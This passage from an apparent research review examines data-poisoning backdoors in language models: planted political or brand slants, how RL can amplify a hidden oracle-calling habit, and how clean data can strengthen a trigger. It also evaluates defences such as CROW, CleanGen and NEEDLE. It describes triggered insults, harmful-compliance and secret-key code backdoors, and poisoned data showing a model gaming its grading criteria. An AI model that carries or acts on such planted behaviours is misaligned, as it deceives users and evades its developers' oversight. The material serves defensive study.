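Taking the reward model from another source, a safeguard similar to one Baumgärtner and colleagues recommended, may not stop a planted bias from growing. Hahm and colleagues tested four independent reward models that score well on a public benchmark. On pairs with similar content, all four usually preferred the answer without "AI". But when they chose among the tampered model's own answers, the share of biased choices still rose with the number of answers available.

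The four reward models scored quality correctly. One of them gave the tampered model's biased answers an average score of −6.3 and its unbiased answers −37.4. A small penalty for the word couldn't offset that difference. Training can therefore amplify a planted bias without a biased reward model, as long as the tampered model's best answers are also its biased ones.

To test the other route, the researchers used reward models trained on the tampered pairs to train two clean models with PPO. The clean models' better answers were not more likely to contain the word. At the point in training when each model's answers were best, Qwen3-4B used the word in 21.4% of answers, up from 10.0% at the start, and Llama-3.2-3B used it in 15.0%, up from 11.0%. These increases are much smaller than the tampered model's, but they show that preference data collected from one model can pass its bias to another.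 In a separate best-of-N test, a reward model with only 5% of its training pairs from the tampered set favoured the word about as much as the original reward model did.

### Attempted remedies

Some developers collect new preference data from the improved model and train again. Hahm and colleagues did this for five rounds, each time restarting from the initial tampered model with a reward model trained on all the pairs collected so far. The bias rose as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, the added pairs came mostly from models that put "AI" in nearly every answer. Both answers contained the word in 64.5% of the pairs, so those pairs gave the reward model no training signal about it. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

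Three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features did no better overall:

- InfoRM, which limits how much information about an answer the reward model can use, kept the bias rate to at most 59%. The trained model's answers beat the original model's only 64% of the time.
- RRM adds training pairs in which the losing answer comes from a different prompt. The bias rate peaked at 67%, and the win rate reached 70%.
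- WARM averages the weights of several reward models. Its win rate passed 90%, but only after the bias rate had reached 100%.

Part of this trade-off comes from the experiment's design. The starting model had learned to give good answers mainly in the biased style, so any method that suppressed the word also suppressed most of the good answers. A typical instruction-tuned model can write a good answer without a planted bias, so the same remedies might reduce its answer quality less.

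The researchers also tried to detect tampering by checking whether a model's answers to one prompt fall into two groups, one with higher rewards. The check flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and 2 for a normal one. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, but only 44% of them contained the trigger, so the method is at best a first screen.

### Reinforcement learning and a tool that is always right

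Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that later training can greatly strengthen a planted habit. The attacker poisons the SFT data of a tool-using agent to teach it to call an "oracle", a question-answering tool that the attacker runs. After SFT, the attack on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 0–0.2% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it succeeded 40–98% of the time on inputs like those in the training data and 13–30% of the time on held-out ones. The attacker had not changed the reinforcement learning data, the reward function or the training code.

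The habit of calling the oracle was rewarded because the attacker can make the oracle always return the correct answer. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, fails in 15 and calls the oracle in the other. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 1/16. The attempt with the call earns 1, so training makes such calls more likely. On an easy problem, all 16 attempts succeed, so an attempt with a call earns no more than the others. Training therefore reinforces the habit through problems that the model can't reliably solve alone.

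This also explains how a habit that tests barely detect can become common. If the model makes the call in 0.2% of attempts, about 3% of groups of 16 attempts would contain one, or about 300 groups in a run of 10,000. Each success makes later calls more likely. If the rate were zero, reinforcement learning would have no calls to reinforce. A developer who tested for the habit only after SFT would probably miss it.

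*PRIOR* (2026) describes the same selection effect in harmless tool use. When training rewards only the final result, whether a model keeps using a tool depends on whether it succeeds more often with the tool than without it.

Zhang also found that the oracle's responses during reinforcement learning can give the model brand preferences that persist after deployment, even when the model no longer calls the tool. This probably works much like alignment tampering, since the promotion comes with a correct answer and rewarding the answer also rewards the promotion.

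However, the brand preference came from the oracle, not from poisoned SFT examples promoting a brand. The prompts and reward were clean, but the attacker still supplied text to the model during the later stage. VPI and AutoPoison give the attacker no such access after SFT. Blocking outside tools during training should prevent this attack, and may be easier than detecting it in the data. Zhang reports that standard guard models did not flag the poisoned data, and that only 4.5% of the alarms raised by language-model auditors were correct.

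Reinforcement learning has had less consistent effects on planted behaviours that bring no extra reward. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a backdoor in coding agents. The backdoor's success rate stayed essentially unchanged while reinforcement learning restored the agents' performance on normal tasks. However, the 4-billion-parameter model needed only six training steps to recover that performance, which leaves little time for a backdoor to fade.

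*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examined preferences that researchers had deliberately trained into models, including one for America and one for cheese. After further reinforcement learning on benign prompts, the models still showed the cheese preference in 90.0–99.7% of tests, but the preference for America in anywhere from 18.8% to 89.0%. Nothing in the reward discouraged either preference, so a planted opinion can weaken without opposing examples, and how much it weakens can depend on the opinion. Perhaps a national preference conflicts with the even-handedness that models learn elsewhere more than a taste for cheese does.

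### Clean data that brings out a backdoor

Clean examples can strengthen a planted behaviour even in supervised training, without any reward. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael while instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that such data can carry traces of a model's traits. A copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. A copy fine-tuned on these lists plus 100,000 clean lists written for other users answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

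Extra training time doesn't explain this, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Increasing the poisoned lists twentyfold without adding clean ones produced at most 4.0%.

The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. All of them contain both the name Michael and a request for numbers, so the model can associate German with either. It tends to choose the request, which is a more prominent feature than a name, and so nothing happens when Michael asks for a story. Clean lists show that requests for numbers don't go with German, which leaves the name. In a simple regression model of this process, the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger is

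$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists a change tied to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated ones ($q=0$) leaves it at 3%.

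The experiments mostly followed this pattern. When general instructions from Alpaca replaced the clean lists, the German disappeared. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria in response to a prompt that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions asked under that prompt. Adding the model's own clean answers to similar tasks raised the rate to 15.7%. Adding Alpaca data instead raised it only to 9.7%, and adding mathematics problems did not raise it.

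All these results come from mixing clean and poisoned examples in one training set, so they don't show that a later stage of clean training would strengthen a backdoor. In the regression model it couldn't, because once the poisoned examples are gone, training on clean examples without the trigger doesn't raise the trigger's coefficient. A real network shares weights between features, so this argument doesn't prove the same is true there.

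The results are relevant to VPI during SFT. When Yan and colleagues mixed in ordinary answers about Biden, the slant weakened, but those examples contained the trigger. Fair answers about other politicians would not contain it and might teach the model that the slant applies only to Biden. Nobody has tested this. VPI also needs less help than the number lists did, because its examples openly show the slant. AutoPoison has no trigger for clean data to isolate, and when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from their examples, the German disappeared in all nine settings they tried. More clean data should therefore dilute a planted brand.

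### Would a VPI or AutoPoison model meet these conditions?

Preference optimization or reinforcement learning probably wouldn't strengthen the bias in a typical VPI model. Alignment tampering requires biased answers to be of higher quality, and the reverse appears to be true here. GPT-4 gave steered answers lower grades on all three topics, especially when the steering was negative, though ChatGPT graded them more leniently.

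Amplification depends on whether a poisoned model's slanted answers score higher than its unslanted answers to the same question. A developer could measure this without further training by sampling many answers to each question about Biden, sorting them by slant, and scoring both groups with the reward model it plans to use.

Even a quality advantage would have little effect if the later training rarely included the topic. Hahm and colleagues chose a trigger phrase that is common in preference data, but Biden seldom comes up there, so a reward model would learn little about him. An independent reward model could still amplify the slant, but only if the reinforcement learning prompts covered the topic.

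Coverage is less of a problem for AutoPoison, and the test without a trigger shows that amplification can work for a bias that appears on any subject. But AutoPoison's brand mentions lack the quality advantage. GPT-4 graded answers containing them almost the same as ordinary ones, much as in the control where the bias rate didn't rise.

An attacker could try to create the advantage by having a stronger model write the poisoned answers. The trained model would then have to learn two levels of quality and connect the better one with the brand. With poison in only a few percent of the data, it might instead improve all its answers slightly without learning that link. If it did learn the link, quality filters would offer little protection, because the poisoned examples would be among the best in the set.

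## Does training designed to remove a hidden bias do better than ordinary alignment?

Defences built to remove backdoors have worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on clean data when the planted behaviour was a fixed insult, but it is less clear that they do when it is a slanted opinion. Tests on models slanted against Joe Biden gave conflicting results for CROW, the main defence that retrains the model, and did not compare it with ordinary later training. CleanGen did better, but it works by checking the model's words against those of a second model, which the developer must already trust.

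### How CROW smooths a model's internal states

Each layer of a language model revises a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) observed in *CROW* that these states change gradually from layer to layer in a clean model, but that a trigger caused abrupt changes in a backdoored model, especially in the early and middle layers. CROW therefore trains the model to keep the changes gradual even when something disturbs its input.

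The developer needs about 100 clean requests with answers and doesn't have to know the trigger. For each batch of examples, the method has four steps:

1. Run the text through the model and measure how much the direction of the hidden states changes between layers:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

2. Calculate which small change to the input numbers $H^{(0)}$ would raise this loss fastest, and make that change: $H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}}=H^{(0)}+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla L_{\text{cons}})$.
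3. Run the disturbed input through the model and measure the loss again, which gives $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.
4. Adjust the weights to lower $L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.

Here $H_t^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$, $N$ is the number of layers, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the clean text, $\epsilon$ sets the size of the disturbance, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to smoothness. The procedure took under four minutes on one GPU.

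The disturbance in step 2 stands in for the unknown trigger. If each of 32 layers enlarged a small disturbance by 10%, it would be 21 times as large after the last layer. Min and colleagues argue that layers trained to change their input only slightly can't amplify a trigger in this way.

This explanation fits an odd trigger word such as "BadMagic" better than it fits a topic. Joe Biden's name is common in ordinary text, and a model could learn to be critical of him without any abrupt change in its hidden states. Smoothing may also make the model less capable, since a layer that changes its input very little can't do much useful processing.

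### When "sentiment steering" means an insult

*BackdoorLLM* defines sentiment steering as slanting a model's answers about a topic, much as Yan and colleagues do. But its experiments add fixed triggers, such as "Discussing OpenAI", to unrelated requests and train the model to give a set response.

That response is "You are stupid!". Min and colleagues, who use the benchmark's attacks, print an example in which the trigger precedes a question about the three primary colours and the model answers with the insult. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), which tests a newer defence on two of the same attacks, also gives the insult as the target. So a result labelled "VPI, sentiment steering" may have nothing to do with opinions of OpenAI.

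The table sorts the published removal results by what the models had actually learned.

| Result | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, main "sentiment steering" tests, including "VPI" | The insult |
| Min and colleagues, comparison of CROW with CleanGen | The insult, or a fixed refusal |
| Min and colleagues, "VPI-Semantic" | Negative answers about Joe Biden |
| *BackdoorLLM*, comparison of defences | A fixed refusal, or compliance with harmful requests |
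| Das and colleagues | Positive or negative answers about Biden, OpenAI and abortion |
| Kim and colleagues, "sentiment steering" | The insult |

The distinction matters because a fixed string is probably easier to remove. *BackdoorLLM* found that CROW cut the rate of planted refusals from 84% to 4.7% on average, but cut planted compliance with harmful requests only from 96% to 86%. The paper attributes this partly to refusals always using the same words, which gives a defence a stable pattern to overwrite, while harmful answers vary. Slanted answers also vary, so they may be similarly hard to remove.

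### CROW against clean fine-tuning

The main tests in *CROW* include a baseline that fine-tunes the poisoned model on the same 100 clean Alpaca examples without the smoothing term. This comes close to directly testing what later training does by itself, although it uses very little supervised training and no preference optimization. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests that still produced the insult.

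| Model | Trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | "Discussing OpenAI" | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Average of five triggers | 33.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | "Discussing OpenAI" | 81.7 | 51.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | Average of five triggers | 57.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B | "Discussing OpenAI" | 72.7 | 20.1 | 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Average of five triggers | 53.3 | 42.5 | 1.8 |

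CROW did at least as well as clean fine-tuning in every row of the table. Clean fine-tuning had erratic results. For the trigger "BadMagic", it cut the rate of the insult from 65% to 21.7% in the smaller Llama model, but in Mistral the rate rose from 92.3% to 99.5%. The clean examples contained no triggers, so they didn't directly train the model not to give the insult when triggered.

Clean fine-tuning, however, left the models more helpful than CROW did. On a test scored out of 10, the poisoned Llama-2-7B models averaged 2.5 before any defence, 5.3 after clean fine-tuning and 3.8 after CROW. CROW's smoothing term evidently kept the same clean examples from restoring as much quality.

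The baseline's results also depend on its settings. Both papers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 clean examples to remove a refusal triggered by "Discussing OpenAI". The refusal rate started at 99%. Min and colleagues reduced it to 77%, while *BackdoorLLM* reports a drop to 11%. A developer can't assume that a short round of clean training will remove most of the behavior or that it will leave most of it in place.

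Only the "VPI-Semantic" test in *CROW* clearly concerns an opinion. With 1% of Alpaca poisoned to make the model negative about Biden, as in the original attack, CROW cut the attack success rate from 38.1% to 0.6% and raised helpfulness from 3.5 to 4.0. But the comparison has no clean fine-tuning baseline, so the 100 clean examples might have removed much of the slant without the smoothing.

### How CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens

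CleanGen doesn't train the model. Instead, it checks the model's output during generation, using a second, trusted model as a reference. The suspect model proposes the next few tokens, four at a time in *BackdoorLLM*'s configuration, and the reference model calculates its own probability for each. CleanGen divides the suspect model's probability for each token by the reference model's to get a suspicion score. If the score reaches a threshold, here 20, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice.

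An insult is easy to catch this way, because a clean model would almost never begin an answer about primary colours with "You". In Min and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2-7B, CleanGen cut the rate of insults to 0% for all five triggers, and the models scored about 4.8 to 4.9 for helpfulness, a point higher than with CROW.

The results for planted refusals differ sharply. Min and colleagues found that between 11% and 67% of triggered requests still produced a refusal under CleanGen. *BackdoorLLM* reports between 0.03% and 0.13% for the same five triggers. But a single refusal among its 200 test requests would be 0.5%, so these figures are probably proportions rather than percentages. That would make them 3% to 13%, which is still far from Min and colleagues' results.

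A subtle slant should be harder to catch than either. Suppose the suspect model starts a critical sentence about Biden with "However" 40% of the time and the reference model does so 4% of the time. The ratio of 10 is below the threshold, so CleanGen keeps the word. Once "However" is in the text, the reference model also assigns a high probability to criticism, so CleanGen has to catch the few words where the answer turns critical.

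The need for a reference model is another limitation of CleanGen. A developer with a trusted model of equal quality could use that one instead. CleanGen makes most sense when the suspect model has skills that the reference lacks, but then the reference may also assign low probability to the words that express those skills.

### Both defences against opinions on a topic

Das and colleagues tested both defences on planted opinions. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to be positive or negative about Biden, OpenAI and abortion. Of the five attacks they compared, two relied on specific trigger words. The other three used the topic itself as the trigger:

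- VPI, with slanted answers written by GPT-4.
- SFT, with slanted answers that came from Llama 2 itself.
- DPO, which marked a slanted answer as better than the model's original one.

Poisoned examples made up 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the training data. These rates are far above the original attack's 1% because Das and colleagues assume that the attacker builds and releases the model.

The slant score is GPT-5-nano's rating of each answer's negativity from 0 to 10, divided by 10. The clean model scored 0.13. These scores average how negative the answers were, so they aren't comparable with the 44.5% from the original attack, which is the share of answers that were negative. The table averages results over the three topics and four poisoning rates. Random guessing on MMLU would score 0.25.

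| Intended slant | Planted with | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU before | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | VPI | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Negative | SFT | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Negative | DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Positive | VPI | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Positive | SFT | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
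| Positive | DPO | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

CleanGen brought every negative slant back to about the clean model's level. CROW removed most of the slant planted with SFT and DPO but none, on average, of the slant planted with VPI. In a second version of the attack, each training answer gave an ordinary response first and then a slanted one. Against this version, CROW cut VPI's average negativity only from 0.48 to 0.44. Answers about abortion became much less negative, but answers about Biden became more negative, rising from 0.45 to 0.67 when all the training data were poisoned.

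This contradicts the near-complete removal that Min and colleagues reported for Biden. The amount of poison could be one reason, since Min and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data. But even at the 5% rate, CROW only cut negativity about Biden from 0.45 to 0.40, so this explanation requires removal to become much harder between 1% and 5%. The two results also aren't directly comparable, because Das and colleagues started from an aligned chat model and measured average negativity.

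CROW also greatly reduced the models' general ability. In the models slanted negatively with SFT, the MMLU score fell from 0.43 to 0.32, where guessing would score 0.25. Part of the reduction in slant might therefore come from general damage. Damage can't be the whole explanation, because in the second version of VPI the MMLU score fell from 0.46 to 0.33 and the slant stayed. The damage was also smaller in a 13-billion-parameter model. When that model had been trained with SFT on data that were all slanted against Biden, CROW cut negativity from 0.44 to 0.10, while MMLU fell from 0.48 to 0.44.

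With CleanGen, the slanted models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 on MMLU, close to the clean model's 0.46. For the models slanted negatively with DPO, this was a rise from an average of 0.36. However, CleanGen requires more memory and computation, because the developer has to keep two models loaded and run both for every answer. CleanGen also had an ideal reference model in this test, the same Llama 2 model from before the poisoning. A developer whose training data were poisoned might have no clean version that had learned the same skills.

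We can learn little about removal from the positive results because there was hardly any positive slant to remove. The lowest negativity score any attack reached was 0.10, against 0.13 for the clean model. Das and colleagues offer two explanations, that Llama 2 was already positive about these topics and that the positive training answers were less predictable to it than the negative ones. Their scale may be a third explanation, because the judge gave 0 to any answer without negativity, whether neutral or glowing. CROW slightly raised the negativity score of the DPO models that were meant to be positive, from 0.15 to 0.19, which Das and colleagues call over-correction.

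These experiments show that CleanGen can suppress a planted opinion. They did not compare either defence with ordinary alignment, so they do not show that CleanGen would have outperformed clean DPO.

### Editing a known backdoor out of the weights

Kim and colleagues developed NEEDLE, a method that removes a backdoor without further training. It assumes that the developer has already found the trigger. The method runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger, averages a layer's hidden states for each set of prompts, and subtracts one average from the other. After a small adjustment, the difference is a direction $b$ that represents the backdoor at that layer.

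Simply removing this direction made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, because it overlapped with the directions that lead to refusal. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and take the part of $b$ that lies outside them, $u=(I-RR^{\top})b$. They then change each output matrix $W$ in the middle and later layers to

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}}.$$

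Since $b^{\top}u=\lVert u\rVert^{2}$, multiplying both sides by $b^{\top}$ gives $b^{\top}W'=0$, so the edited matrix's output has no component along the backdoor direction. Since $R^{\top}u=0$, its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. A further correction compensates for the effects of edits in earlier layers.

Averaged over six attacks, NEEDLE cut the attack success rate from over 99% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and 5.0% in Qwen3-4B, with less than 1% relative loss of ability. CROW cut the rate to 5.0% in Gemma, but Gemma lost 14.8% of its ability, and the rate in Qwen was still 63.3%. After clean fine-tuning, the rate was 69.3% in Gemma and 65.4% in Qwen.

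On the insult, though, a simpler method did slightly better. The developer inserts the known trigger into ordinary Alpaca requests, keeps the clean answers, and fine-tunes the model on these pairs. This left the insult in 0% to 1% of answers, compared with 0.5% to 3% for NEEDLE. The same training failed against a backdoor that inserted a secret key into computer code. That backdoor still succeeded in 84% to 91.5% of tests. This fits the argument about coverage, since most Alpaca requests don't ask for code. Examples that contain the trigger help if they also resemble the requests that produce the behaviour.

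Kim and colleagues did not test NEEDLE on a biased opinion about a topic, and the method would need changes to handle one. A developer can compare the same request with and without the word "BadMagic", but removing Biden from a question about him changes the subject. The difference between the two averages would then include everything the model knows about Biden, and deleting it might remove that knowledge along with the slant. Comparing slanted and fair answers to the same questions might avoid this, but the developer would first have to obtain the fair answers.

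### Keeping DPO from reinforcing a trait

Another approach changes preference training itself. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts to show the trait. They also replaced 5% of the DPO pairs with new ones in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. Unlike in clean alignment, the preference data were poisoned too.

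They tried four ways to stop DPO from teaching the trait:

- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training and drops it afterwards, as Tan and colleagues did with SFT.
- Activation steering pushes the model's hidden states towards the trait during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it.
- Reward shaping subtracts a penalty for the trait from the reward: $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda s(x,y)$, where $s$ measures how strongly the answer shows the trait.
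- Token filtering leaves out the tokens that express it.

All four methods could substantially reduce the trait compared with ordinary DPO on the poisoned pairs. Token filtering was less reliable for diffuse traits such as overconfidence, which isn't tied to particular words. A political slant is also diffuse, but a brand name is about as easy to locate as the word "goblin".

Stopping DPO from reinforcing a bias does not remove the bias. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.1$, a brand appears in 10% of answers after SFT, and a reward advantage of 0.2 raises that to 45%. Reward shaping that subtracts 0.2 from answers with the brand would cancel the advantage and leave the brand at 10%. Lowering that to 1.5% would require a penalty of 0.4, so that answers with the brand score 0.2 worse than the others.

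The methods also require the developer to name the trait. To find candidates, Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into many recognizable features, and look for features that appear more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Across whole datasets, this predicted very accurately which features DPO would change ($R^2=0.9$). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were weaker ($R^2=0.58$), partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. Questions about Biden would be rarer still if they were as uncommon as in Alpaca. The search examines preference data, so it would not find a slant that exists only in the SFT data.

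### What the developer has to know first

| Method | What the developer needs | What they must know about the poison | Tested on topical opinions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROW | 100 clean examples | Nothing | Yes, with conflicting results |
| CleanGen | A trusted second model | Nothing | Yes, successfully for negative slants |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted | Clean examples of the affected kind of request | The trigger | No |
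| NEEDLE | Prompts with and without the trigger | The trigger and the behaviour | No |
| Changes to DPO | A description of the trait, or answers with and without it | The trait | No, only broad traits |

A developer could apply CROW or CleanGen as a precaution, but their drawbacks make that unattractive without some reason to suspect a bias. The other methods need information that is hard to get for a narrow slant. A developer who suspected a slant on Biden could test for it with a few hundred questions and then write preference pairs that favour balanced answers about him. That would be ordinary preference training with better coverage, and any specialized defence against a known slant would have to outperform it.
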